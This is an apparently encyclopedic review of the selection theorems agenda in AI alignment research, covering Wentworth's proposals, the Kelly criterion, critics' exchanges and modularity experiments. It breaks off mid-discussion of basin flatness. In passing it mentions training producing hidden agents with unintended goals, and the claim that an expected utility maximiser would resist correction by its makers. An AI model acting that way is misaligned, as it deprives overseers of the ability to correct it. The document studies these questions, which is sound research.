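# The selection theorems agenda, 2021–2026: its results, its originator's reappraisals and its critics

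## The 2021 proposal and what it promised

The selection theorems agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who posts as johnswentworth, proposed it in September 2021 on LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the field's theoretical work. In this literature, an agent is a system that acts as though it had goals, such as an animal, a company or possibly a trained neural network. Agents generally come from a process that keeps some designs and discards others. Evolution keeps organisms that reproduce, markets leave money with traders who trade well, and gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, changes a network little by little to lower its error. Wentworth's idea was that such processes ought to favour certain features again and again, that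 people could prove theorems about which features these are, and that the theorems would apply to AI systems not yet built.

### Selection theorems and type signatures

In the founding post, *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth defined a selection theorem as a result about which agent type signatures a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. In programming, a function's type signature gives the kinds of data it takes and returns, so "add 1" and "multiply by 2" share a signature, since each takes a number and returns a number. For an agent, Wentworth split the idea into three questions.

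- Representation: what are the agent's main parts, and what sort of mathematical object is each one? A goal could be a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, or a committee of several utility functions.
- Interfaces: what passes between the parts, and between the agent and the world?
- Embedding: how do these abstract parts correspond to the cells, circuits or network weights that make up the physical system?

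*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), by the LessWrong user adamk, illustrates the distinctions with floor-cleaning robots. One robot wants a polished floor until it has polished it, then wants the polish gone, so it applies and removes polish forever. If someone holds a photograph of another room up to its camera, it behaves as if it were in that room, because its world model (its information about its surroundings and how they respond) is just the current camera image. A better robot remembers the room regardless of what it currently sees, and ranks rooms consistently from worse to better. A third robot has the wrong interface. It issues English instructions such as "pick up mop" instead of driving its motors, so it never moves.

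Wentworth praised the examples in a comment and made the point about goals more precise. The good robot probably has a function from states of the room to a real number, which it acts to increase. The bad one might have a function from states of the room to the state it wants next. Those preferred states can form a loop, which is impossible if each step must raise the number. A manufacturer who scraps the worse prototypes will therefore tend to end up with robots of the first kind, even without thinking about utility functions. The environment also affects what world model is needed. A raw image would work well for playing Pac-Man, because the screen shows everything there is to know.

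A selection theorem may describe optima without mentioning selection. It may cover all optima, most optima, or only those under one particular kind of pressure. It may also describe broad optima, which are good solutions surrounded by a large region of nearly equally good ones, and which a search is more likely to find. Wentworth's leading examples were the coherence theorems, according to which an agent that avoids certain losses acts as if it maximised expected utility. These theorems do not model a population, mutation or a training run. They establish that a strategy of any other form does worse than some available alternative. Predictions about real agents also require the premise that the selection process can reach the better strategy and will keep it once found. That premise concerns evolution, gradient descent or a particular market, and cannot be derived from mathematics about optimal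 strategies.

A theorem does not have to cover the whole agent, either. It usually assumes some parts of the type signature, often implicitly, and derives others. For instance, the coherence theorems assume an agent that interacts with its environment only through bets with outcomes fixed in advance, and derive a utility function and a probability distribution.

### Why alignment seemed to need them

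Wentworth came to these questions from biology and finance, as he told the interviewer Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking the concentration around it over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information, modelling the world and making decisions. Yet the models they write down are systems of chemical equations, in which nobody can point to a goal or a world model. Neural networks present the same difficulty on a larger scale. People have strong intuitions that a network is trying to do something, but no reliable way to work out what it is from the network's billions of numbers.

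This is a practical problem for alignment, because anyone who wants an AI to act on human values needs to know what kind of thing a human value is. The standard answers differ. In the coherence theorems, utility depends on the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers usually define it over states of the world or whole histories of states. Wentworth thought human goals fitted none of these descriptions, since people seem to care about things in their own picture of the world (he called them latent variables) that no bet could settle directly.

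Filan objected that a very powerful AI may resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles a bacterium, and asked why one should not study the ideal directly. Wentworth replied that ideal agents matter because real ones approach them as a limiting case, and that real agents are the best evidence about what the ideal looks like. If no trader can extract free money from a market, and the market still does not behave like a single utility maximiser, the theory of ideal agents needs correcting. He also told Filan that "selection theorems" was a bad name.

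### A worked example: the Kelly criterion

Wentworth's list of existing selection theorems included the Kelly criterion. Kelly (1956) derived it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for a gambler who receives baseball results over a noisy private wire and can still bet at the original odds.

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and a bookmaker who pays even money. A bettor stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth on heads each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses the bettor has

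starting wealth × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Since wealth multiplies from bet to bet, the quantity to follow is its logarithm, which adds. In a long run of bets the share of wins settles at 0.6 and the share of losses at 0.4, so the growth of log wealth per bet settles at

G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

With a stake of 20% this comes to 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about +0.020, and wealth doubles roughly every 34 bets. With a stake of 50% it comes to 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.693, or about −0.034, and wealth halves roughly every 20 bets, even though each bet is in the bettor's favour. One win and one loss leave 96% of the money at the 20% stake (1.2 × 0.8), but only 75% at the 50% stake (1.5 × 0.5). The surplus of wins over losses is enough to make up the 4% shortfall but not the 25% one. A bettor who stakes everything goes broke at the first tails, and the chance of lasting ten bets is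 0.6^10, about 0.6%.

The best stake is the one at which the slope of G is zero. This gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2, or in general 2p − 1 for a probability p of winning. According to *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018), staking more than a critical fraction ends in ruin, while staking less lets wealth grow without limit. For this coin the critical fraction is about 39%.

| Stake per bet | Expected gain per bet | Long-run growth of log wealth per bet | Median result of $25 after 300 bets |
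|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4% | about +0.020 | about $10,500 |
| 50% | +10% | about −0.034 | about a tenth of a cent |
| 100% | +20% | none: ruin at the first loss | nothing |

The order of the three stakes by expected gain is the reverse of their order by growth. The average after 300 bets at a 50% stake is about 65 trillion dollars, but nearly all of it comes from a few very lucky runs, and the typical bettor has nothing left. Kelly acknowledged that staking everything maximises the average, but called this "little comfort" to a gambler who will almost certainly be broke.

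Suppose many bettors play this game, each with a different fixed stake, and one of them stakes 20%. With probability one, that bettor eventually gets ahead of each of the others and stays ahead, whatever any of them wants. Kelly stressed that the logarithm appears because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. The result is a selection theorem in the most literal sense, because it is about who ends up with the money and gives no reason why anyone ought to bet that way.

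People do not bet that way by default either. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin, with the odds stated in bold and winnings capped at $250. In their simulations, betting a constant 10% to 20% of the balance on each flip reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen people bet their whole balance on a single flip, and only five had heard of the Kelly criterion. The experiment does not count against the theorem, which is about the bettors who remain after a long time. But it is a reason not to read such theorems as descriptions of agents that have not yet been through much selection.

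#### What the result assumes

Kelly considered it essential that the bettor be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount staked. To show why reinvestment matters, he described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. So when wealth doesn't compound, the same selection pressure favours a different goal. Kelly's proof also assumes independent bets and a game that never ends, and it compares his gambler only with others who stick to a fixed rule. Later work removed the restriction to fixed rules. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, report that in the limit, with probability one, a Kelly bettor grows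 richer than an otherwise identical bettor of any other kind.

The same authors examined a market where Kelly bettors set the odds among themselves. The price equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and each payout shifts wealth between them exactly as Bayes' rule would shift belief between hypotheses. If two bettors each hold half the money and put the chance of an event at 60% and 40%, the price is 50%. If the event happens, the first bettor's share of the money rises from 50% to 60%. In a simulation with 100 bettors whose opinions never changed, the price still tracked the observed frequency of the event closely, because money moved to the bettors with better forecasts.

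It is less clear how far this carries over to real markets. Blume and Easley proved that maximising expected log wealth is the fittest portfolio rule when every trader saves at the same rate. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* discusses their theorem alongside another result, that all traders with correct beliefs survive if their utility functions meet a technical condition. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) measured each trader's regret, meaning the shortfall in growth from the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. They found that a trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. A learning method whose regret grows only as the logarithm of time, which is very low, still loses its whole share of the market to a Bayesian who started with a finite list of hypotheses that included the true one. If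 the list omits the true hypothesis, the Bayesian loses its whole share instead, even when the hypotheses on the list are only slightly wrong.

Kelly-style selection also needs many rounds, so it may never finish in a process that replaces its participants quickly. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models traders who have finite lives, with new ones continually entering. In the model, traders with more accurate beliefs die before their accuracy has paid off.

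#### What it leaves open

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem determines only how the surviving bettor behaves. One bettor might calculate logarithms before every flip, another might follow a learned rule of thumb such as "stake a fifth", and a third might have an inborn taste for modest bets. If they place the same bets, their fortunes grow at the same rate, so selection on wealth cannot distinguish them. In terms of the type signature, the Kelly result supplies a representation (probabilities, with log wealth as the goal) and an interface (bets go out, observations come in). On embedding, it shows only that the bettor behaves as if these parts were there. It does not guarantee that a successful trading program contains a logarithmic utility function. Alignment researchers who want to read a trained network's goals from its internals need a much stronger result.

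### The promises

Wentworth expected most selection theorems in the short to medium term to address just one aspect of type signatures. Researchers could use many together to narrow down the possibilities, he wrote, as long as the assumptions were general and realistic enough. His definition covers a great many results. When the researcher Linda Linsefors mentioned a paper she had co-written, which put simple learning algorithms into environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions, Wentworth replied that it was definitely a selection theorem. A growing list of theorems is therefore weak evidence of success. The agenda's success depends on whether some real system satisfies the assumptions of several theorems at once, because only then can their conclusions be combined.

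He expected most of the core ideas to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps even one, though he added that the programme would be useful even if they didn't. More ambitiously, he claimed that sufficiently good selection theorems would get the field most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked why knowing what selection produces would lead quickly to a solution if there is a real problem to solve.

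Most of Wentworth's answer was about human values. Ambitious value learning is the project of building an AI that works out what people value and then optimises for it. A given set of choices will fit many combinations of goals and mistakes, and Shah's earlier writing had concluded, in Wentworth's summary, that the project would need more assumptions. Humans are products of natural selection, so a theorem about what natural selection produces would be a principled source of such assumptions. With theorems about embedding, researchers could also learn about values from the structure of the brain as well as from behaviour. Wentworth thought the main bottleneck in choosing a goal for an AI was not knowing what kind of thing human values are.

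The rest of the answer dealt with agents that nobody intended to create. Training might produce a network containing an agent whose goals differ from those the training was meant to instil. Selection theorems would describe the pressures under which such agents arise and the goals and world models they are likely to have, and would offer a way to look for them directly in the trained system. Wentworth argued that without a theory, people searching a network for hidden agents do not know what to look for.

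Three days after the founding post, Wentworth published *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), a list of the theorems he hoped for. It starts from a signature he took from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, (A → B) → A, where A stands for actions and B for outcomes. The inner arrow is the agent's model of which outcomes follow from which actions, and the agent as a whole takes that model as input and outputs an action. Wentworth expected to find theorems showing that some chunks of the physical world reduce to this form when summarised at a high level.

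Of the problems on the list, Wentworth was most interested in the one that Kelly's theorem leaves open, whether evolved agents have separate internal parts for world model, goals and search. This is a version of what researchers call the agent structure problem: must a system that behaves like an agent also be built like one inside? He thought the answer was yes for large agents evolved in sufficiently complex environments. He expected the key results to come from two properties, breadth and robustness, rather than from the existing style of theorem, which shows that anything without the right form is suboptimal. A search cannot reach a very good design if every neighbouring design is useless, so the designs it finds should be broad, meaning that similar designs also work well. The search also works from a limited sample of situations, so its designs should be robust, meaning that small changes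 in the environment do not ruin them.

### "The Plan"

In December 2021 Wentworth added a schedule and odds in *The Plan*, which has two substantive steps: sorting out the field's basic confusions about agency, then ambitious value learning. Within the first step, abstraction came before selection theorems. Wentworth wanted a general method for extracting from any system the high-level concepts that summarise it. He conjectured that many of these are natural abstractions, summaries that many different minds would come to use because of how the world is structured. He compared the method to a thermometer. Without it, there would be no dependable way to tell whether a given network has a concept of a tree, or contains an agent. Selection theorems were "the next big piece", and he expected them to get him most of the rest of the way. He would begin with why evolved and trained systems are so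 often modular, meaning divided into parts with few connections between them.

He explained why he wanted proofs, or at least mathematical arguments, rather than measurements alone. Researchers could train many networks, measure each one's modularity and fit a curve to the results, but the curve would fail once an engineer tried something far outside the range of the data, as engineers constantly do. An argument that explains why modularity appears, and under which conditions, can be adapted to a new kind of system.

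The post contains three forecasts definite enough to check:

- Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions would be ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, while Wentworth moved on to other things.
- The field would go within about five years from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. That puts the date at around the end of 2026.
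- The plan as a whole had a better than 50/50 chance of working in time. Wentworth's median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 10 to 15 years away.

The first of these is the most specific because it includes a product and a deadline. Wentworth immediately weakened the second, saying that he would at the very least have a workable paradigm himself, but that whether anyone else adopted it was a more open question. He said the five-year figure came from eyeballing the rate of progress and from a gut feeling about how close the existing ideas were to the right ones.

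Wentworth gave a reason to expect faster progress than his predecessors had made. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the best-known group working on the theory of agency, had in his view mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guarantees, which led it to study agents that prove theorems about their successors. He thought a general theory of agents should be easier to find, because researchers could check it against data from bacteria, markets and neural networks. He counted crossing the theory–practice gap, the distance between a theorem and a method that works on real trained systems, as part of the research. He expected this to take most of the effort, but to be very hard only the first few times.

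## How other researchers received the proposal, 2021–2024

Most researchers who commented on the proposal liked it, though several doubted parts of it. Nearly all of them were judging its promise, because it had not yet produced much work.

### Shah's exchange with Wentworth

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and wrote the *Alignment Newsletter* in a personal capacity, posted a draft of his summary under Wentworth's founding post. He wrote that he was not against this kind of work, though people sometimes expected him to be because he had argued that coherence theorems alone do not imply goal-directed behaviour. He thought it plausible that the programme would find theorems whose assumptions real AI systems were likely to satisfy, and that people would learn something from them about how such systems behave. He did not expect it to produce a theorem that derives an existential catastrophe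 solely from the assumption that an agent is intelligent.

The draft presented selection theorems as a guide to the AI systems that people will build. Wentworth replied that they could also describe humans, and that he expected this to be their most important use, followed by describing agents that training might create by accident and then agents that people design on purpose. He gave an example of the argument he had in mind. If evolution selects for agents that no alternative strategy beats across the board, and a coherence theorem shows that such agents maximise expected utility, then evolution selects for humans who maximise expected utility. The conclusion is false because humans do not have a utility function. Wentworth blamed the theorem's hidden assumptions and thought that the same form of argument would work with better theorems. One of those assumptions is that the agent has no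 internal state, such as a memory that affects what it prefers. He pointed out that agents trained on games often have internal state, so Shah limited his claim about machine learning to agents without it. On this evidence, the programme's best-known theorems did not yet apply to humans or to many trained agents.

When Shah asked how the theorems would solve alignment, Wentworth pointed to human values and hidden agents. He added that a theory of how selection shaped human values might also show how precisely any formula could describe them. This explains why the theorems would be useful, but it supports his claim that they would get the field "most of the way" only if the main obstacle is not knowing what kind of thing values are. Someone who knew that would still have to learn what people value and build a system that pursues it.

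Shah said he now understood Wentworth's position a lot better, and rewrote his opinion. The version in the *Alignment Newsletter* of October 2021 leaves out the sentence about catastrophe and adds that the programme might show how to better infer human values. Shah was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI, but he thought selection theorems would be "more useful than other types of alignment research I have seen proposed".

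### Whether people can choose how to model an agent

In a comment on Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner questioned whether there was a right type signature to find. He wrote that he might sometimes want to model people as believing sentences, and at other times as holding probabilities or as moving between contexts by fixed rules. The choice seemed to him to depend on what he wanted the model for.

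Steiner's example was the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which treats an action as a function from states of the world to consequences. Savage assumed that anyone who can take two actions can also take any mixture of them, following one in some states and the other in the rest. Steiner objected that this is nothing like how people work, because their psychology limits which actions they consider. He also imagined two researchers who want to extract a person's preferences, one as a ranking of actions and the other as a utility function, together with a world model and a statement of where the function is valid. He asked how a selection theorem would settle their disagreement.

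Wentworth replied that natural selection produced the psychology Steiner was describing, and that selection theorems are meant for questions such as which data structures could represent it, given that origin. Both researchers would work internally with whatever structure the theorems suggested. The first would use it to score and sort the actions, and the second would compute a utility function as an approximation and work out where it holds.

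Steiner still expected to choose such interfaces by what people need from them, such as being able to compare how two models rate the same possible future. Wentworth answered that the system being modelled may not suit an interface chosen this way. For example, a single best estimate with a margin of error works well if the model's probability distribution has one peak, but badly if it has several. If a train is equally likely to arrive close to 9:00 or close to 10:00, its average arrival time is 9:30, but it almost never arrives then.

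The example shows that some summaries are wrong for some systems, whatever the user prefers, but not that each system has only one right summary. Someone could accurately describe the train by its two likely times, by the chance that it comes before 9:30, or by the full distribution. The best choice depends on whether the person is meeting a passenger or planning a timetable. So Wentworth's reply limits which summaries a user can choose, but leaves some of the freedom Steiner described.

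Steiner partly agreed. He accepted that if programmers label some of a model's parameters "world model" and others "preferences", and then train it only to predict a person accurately, what those parameters learn need not match their labels. With enough computing power, the model will find a way to simulate the person that bypasses the labels. But his remedy was a learning method that balances a model's error and complexity differently, and it did not involve selection theorems.

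Edouard Harris, another commenter, raised a related question under Wentworth's list of wanted theorems. Wentworth had complained that economists and AI researchers define utility over things their agents cannot bet on. Harris asked what was wrong with treating those agents as if they were betting on lotteries over such things. Wentworth said that the lotteries' probabilities would have to come from somewhere outside the theorem. He wanted to state in what sense *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock does not, and a careless choice of model makes the claim trivially true of both. For comparison, he described how someone can infer the market's implied probabilities for a stock's future prices from the prices of options on it. Harris said that the exchange had got him interested in selection theorems as a research angle. Wentworth's reply to Harris is also a better answer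 to Steiner than the one about point estimates, because it lets a modeller choose among several descriptions but rules out any that would fit a rock equally well.

### From a theorem to a real system

In October 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi analysed how a selection theorem is supposed to produce knowledge about the world. He divided each theorem into a form of selection, a class of environments and a constraint on the agents that selection favours.

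The selection can be a mechanism, such as natural selection or gradient descent, or a criterion, such as "nobody can offer this agent a set of bets that it is sure to lose". A mechanism always comes with a criterion, but the reverse is not true, so anyone who uses a theorem about a criterion must also explain why some real process would enforce it. The criterion may also implicitly assume the property the theorem is supposed to establish.

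Shimi thought Wentworth's definition did not make clear enough that the broad class of environments is an assumption of the theorem, not part of its conclusion. A coherence proof needs the environment to contain, for every incoherent agent, a bet that makes the agent lose money. Including more situations makes the theorem easier to prove but harder to use, because all of them must then occur in the real world. The ideal class is therefore the smallest one for which the proof still works.

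Shimi observed that existing theorems constrain only agents' behaviour, while alignment researchers want conclusions about their internal structure. Theorists usually prove behavioural theorems by starting from a behaviour and looking for a criterion that only agents with that behaviour meet. This shows which criterion would select for the behaviour, but not what evolution or gradient descent actually produces. A structural theorem has to start from the selection mechanism. It can show at most that selected systems will probably have the structure, because a search can always find a good design without it by chance.

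| Step | What someone has to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a structural theorem | Designs with the structure are easier to find, or make up most of those selected | The same selection easily finds many designs without it, or the real process searches a different set of designs |
| Check that it applies | The real process selects as the theorem assumes, and the real environment is of the right kind | Selection works differently in ways that change the outcome, or the environment lacks situations the proof needs |
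| Interpret the conclusion | Each term in the theorem corresponds to something in the real system | The terms fit several things, or nothing |

Researchers can look for most of these failures by experiment, such as by training many networks and counting how many have the predicted structure. The last step is harder, and Shimi, who believed that most applications of theorems to the real world go wrong there, had no method to offer. For example, someone who applies the Kelly criterion to an investment fund has to decide what counts as the bettor's wealth. The fund's capital compounds from one bet to the next, but the manager's fees may not, and Kelly showed that a gambler whose winnings don't compound should bet differently.

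### The 2021 Review

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess posts that are at least a year old. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), 238 people voted, and the founding post came 25th of the 149 posts that had received reviews, while *The Plan* came 22nd.

Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, reviewed Wentworth's post favourably. She thought it gave a rigorous way to think about inductive biases for agency, meaning a learning method's tendency to settle on agent-like solutions when others would fit its training equally well. She praised its detailed advice on how to make progress and called the agenda one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applied directly to machine learning systems. She did not cite a result, and the theorems Wentworth had listed were mostly about bets and behaviour, so their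 direct application to machine learning was still a prospect in early 2023.

DragonGod, a pseudonymous user who described himself as an aspiring selection theorist, wrote a longer review. He thought that Wentworth had avoided a risk of theoretical alignment research, that of building ever more abstract concepts that have less and less to do with real AI systems. He hoped that selection theorems would do for AI safety what complexity theory does for algorithms, and illustrated this with a theorem about sorting.

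An algorithm that sorts n items must distinguish all n! orders in which they might arrive. If it works by comparing two items at a time, each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows roughly in proportion to n log n. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. Since 2^21 is about 2.1 million and 2^22 is about 4.2 million, no such algorithm can always sort ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons. This holds for any programming language and any computer.

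DragonGod expected selection theorems to survive changes in AI technology in the same way. He was most excited about properties that emerge in the limit of ever stronger optimisation, because they should become more dependable as systems grow and because a limit is often easier to describe mathematically than any point on the way there.

One weakness of the comparison is that anyone can read a sorting program and check that it works by comparing items, whereas it is much harder to check that a training run satisfies the assumptions of a selection theorem. Results about limits can also mislead. The Kelly bettor is certain to get ahead of rivals with other fixed stakes eventually, but the theorem doesn't specify how long that will take. DragonGod also had no example of a safety guarantee. He offered the claim that an expected utility maximiser will naturally resist correction by its makers,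 which would be an impossibility result, and noted that the researcher Jessica Taylor had told him this was more of an intuition than a theorem. He expected "no fundamental difficulty" in proving positive guarantees, but did not sketch one.

### Systems that may not be agents

DragonGod's main reservation was about the word "agent". He had learned from the coherence theorems that an unrealistic assumption can leave a theorem describing systems that don't matter, and he worried that Wentworth's programme was repeating the mistake at a higher level. His example was the base language model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. Such models are powerful but do not fit the traditional picture of an agent. He wrote that any physical system, even a calculator, can be described as an agent in an environment, but that describing a calculator this way doesn't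 help anyone predict what it will do. If the first artificial general intelligence came mostly from training on text prediction, theorems about agents might not apply to it.

The sorting theorem has the same limitation. It remains true, but its lower bound doesn't apply to programs that use counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs without comparing items and so can run faster.

He proposed widening the programme to cover everything that optimisation produces, which he called artifacts. His examples included the human brain, trained networks, the quicksort algorithm and the decimal 1.41421356237, an approximation to the square root of 2 produced by Newton's method. Researchers would use one family of theorems to infer what sort of artifact results from an objective, and another to infer the objective from an artifact.

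Shimi had already remarked that the logic of selection theorems does not require the selected thing to be an agent, so the method could still work after the change. The conclusions might become less useful, though, because a theorem that covers both brains and decimals cannot establish much about goals or world models, which alignment researchers want to know about. DragonGod also wanted to ignore how the optimisation works and consider only its objective, its strength and the designs available to it. That conflicts with the approach Wentworth favoured for studying internal structure, which relies on how a search moves from one design to its neighbours.

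A narrower reply is to keep the word "agent" and limit the objection to systems that only predict text. Developers generally train a base model further before releasing it, often by rewarding success at tasks, which is selection for performance in Wentworth's sense. The objection would still apply to whatever the model learned earlier from predicting text. Wentworth also listed as an open question whether a given system has well-defined goals or a world model at all, so a theorem showing that some kinds of training do not produce agents would have counted as a success.

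### Output after two years

Around the end of 2023 the researcher Thomas Kwa added a short assessment under Wentworth's post. He considered the post valuable, mainly for the lesson that any argument about coherence should ultimately be about selection. On this view, someone who claims that future AIs will be coherent should be able to name the process that eliminates the incoherent ones. But he had not seen much research into selection theorems in the couple of years since, and related work on inductive biases did not seem to have good applications yet. He suggested that the problem might be "too hard for where the field is right now".

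LessWrong's records fit his impression. By the end of 2023 about fifty posts and comments had linked to Wentworth's post, so people had noticed it. But the forum lists only eight posts tagged "Selection Theorems" from 2022, one from 2023, and none from 2024 until December. Several of the 2022 posts explain or discuss the idea without proving anything new. Wentworth had advertised the programme as having many starting points and being open to newcomers who hadn't read the whole alignment literature. The shortage of work two years later is evidence against that claim more than against the theorems themselves.

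The list is an incomplete measure of output because it covers only forum posts and depends on users to add the tag. The two entries from December 2024 both explain "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model", an academic paper containing a theorem about world models. Anyone who looked only for work under Wentworth's label would have missed the paper until those explanations appeared.

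## The search for theorems about modularity and broad optima, 2021–2023

The first organised attempt to prove new theorems for the agenda began in early 2022. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, none of whom had worked on alignment before, wanted to work out when evolved and trained systems become modular, which Wentworth had named as the next problem after abstraction. They started at the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, with Wentworth as their mentor, and continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

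### Why broad optima might be modular

Wentworth believed that most of the gap between theories of agency and real agents came from searches finding broad and robust optima. In *The Plan*, he listed four properties that might follow, though he had only informal arguments for them: modularity, good performance on new cases, compression of information, and goal-directedness.

The argument about modularity starts from the idea that a module does a lot internally but passes little information to the rest of the system. Many changes inside a module therefore don't affect its output or the performance of the whole system. This means a modular design should have many equally good neighbours, which makes it easier for a search to find. A design that still works after small changes is also less likely to depend on accidents of the training data, so it should be more likely to work on new cases.

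One reader objected that an undivided network is itself one very large module, and its insides can change in many ways too. The argument therefore needs a further step to show that dividing a network adds freedom. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Wentworth's list of wanted theorems, thought evolution might work against modularity. It seemed to him to favour body plans in which a small mutation makes a big change that is not automatically bad, such as an extra body segment, whereas hiding changes inside modules would limit their effects.

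In Wentworth's formula for breadth, a large determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how a surface curves, indicated a broad peak. A reader who hoped to join the camp pointed out that in one dimension a larger second derivative means a narrower peak. Wentworth conceded that he might have made a sign error that reversed the argument.

### Kashtan and Alon's experiment

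The team took its question from Wentworth's earlier post *Evolution of Modularity*. Animals have separate hearts and livers, but when researchers evolve small neural networks with genetic algorithms, which mutate designs and keep the best, everything in the networks usually ends up connected to everything else. Biologists had proposed several reasons for the difference.

| Proposed cause of modularity | Evidence | The team's doubts |
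|---|---|---|
| Goals change one part at a time, so modular organisms adapt faster | Kashtan and Alon's simulations | Not all environments seem to change this way |
| Modular organisms can improve one function without harming others | Simulated gene networks became modular when they needed several overlapping patterns of activity | The simulations covered only one setting, and nobody seems to have followed them up |
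| Some adaptations are infeasible without modules | Networks that learn two tasks form useless connections between them | The researchers chose the modular layout in advance, so the study doesn't explain how evolution would find it |
| Connections are costly | Clune, Mouret and Lipson's simulations | This fits brains better than signalling molecules in bacteria |

The team concentrated on the first explanation. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had evolved tiny networks to recognise certain patterns in the left and right halves of a grid of eight pixels, four wide and two high. The networks became tangled when the goal was always "left and right". When the goal switched every few rounds between "left and right" and "left or right", they developed one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only this final part had to change when the goal did. Alon emphasised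 that the effect depends on the goals sharing subproblems.

The team tried to explain why this should happen. It called a change of goal modular if there is a pair of networks, one good at each goal, that differ only in the parameters of a single module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions to explore after each switch. But a reader noticed that a large network can often do a task with 10% of its parameters. A switch between two unrelated goals would then count as modular, because the useful 10% could differ while the idle 90% stayed the same. The team accepted the criticism.

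It also failed to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result. Its networks were not modular under either fixed or changing goals, across all the mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies tested. The replication used a simpler rule for choosing parents and left out a second experiment with logic circuits, so it does not refute the original finding. But if changing goals explain modularity throughout biology, the effect should not depend on such details.

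Clune, Mouret and Lipson had used almost the same task in 2013, with a fixed goal and a penalty for connections. Their networks became modular, and adapted faster than non-modular ones when the researchers switched the goal once. This suggested to the team that its own networks might have failed to become modular because they met the same two goals repeatedly. A network can become tuned to that particular switch, and a non-modular design may handle it even better than a modular one. The team could avoid this by drawing goals at random from a large set with the same subtasks, so that no goal comes up twice. The team also considered a simpler explanation, that its search could not find the modular solutions at all.

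In June 2022 the team published ten experiments for others to run, because it had only one person coding. One was to train a network on pairs of handwritten digits to compute a × (first digit) + b × (second digit), with a and b changing during training. A reader tried this and measured how much the network's internal activity changed when one digit did. In a fully modular network, much of the activity should stay the same. Over roughly four runs of each version, the score was about 0.68 with fixed multipliers and 0.55 with changing ones, but the reader was not satisfied that it measured modularity.

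The team's own tests on the pixel task gave some early support to the idea that modular solutions are broader. The team ultimately wanted a theorem specifying when modularity arises in any kind of system, and thought that finding one would require a better definition of modularity.

### Looking for a definition

Most researchers measured modularity with a score from network theory called Q, which is the share of links that fall inside modules minus the share that would fall there by chance. In a network of two triangles joined by a single link, six of the seven links, or 86%, are inside a triangle. Random wiring with the same number of links at each point would put 50% there, so Q is about 0.36.

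Measuring modularity in a neural network requires choosing how to turn its weights into connection strengths, and the team found no choice that was clearly right. For example, two strong connections may always cancel each other out, so that nothing passes between the parts they join. The choice also affects the results. According to Daniel Filan, who had worked on earlier studies that found modularity in modern networks, a rerun with a different measure found no more modularity than chance would produce.

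The team proposed to measure the information that parts of a network send each other by setting one part to values it would not normally take for a given input and seeing whether the other part responds. The intervention is needed because two parts can have information in common without communicating. Suppose one half of a network counts the ducks in a picture and the other counts the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts rise and fall together even if neither half sends the other anything. The method gave sensible answers in a thought experiment about coin tosses, but the team had not tested it on anything more complicated, and finding the best division of a large network this way would take far too much computing.

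By then the team also doubted whether modules should be defined as groups of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It turned to features, the separate quantities a network computes, which led it back to the question of broad optima.

### Flat regions of the loss

A network's loss is the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss is flat around a solution, many nearby parameter settings work equally well. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), written during a training programme for alignment researchers, Vivek Hebbar studied what causes this flatness. He considered networks that have more parameters than training examples and fit every example perfectly.

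Suppose there are N parameters and k examples. Each example puts one condition on the parameters, so the settings that satisfy all the conditions usually form a surface with N − k dimensions. The surface can be larger only if some conditions overlap. To detect overlap, Hebbar took the gradient of the network's output for each example, which lists how the output responds to each parameter, and collected these gradients in a matrix G. A shorter version of the post gives the bound:

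dimension of the surface ≤ N − rank(G)

The rank is the number of gradients that are truly independent of one another.

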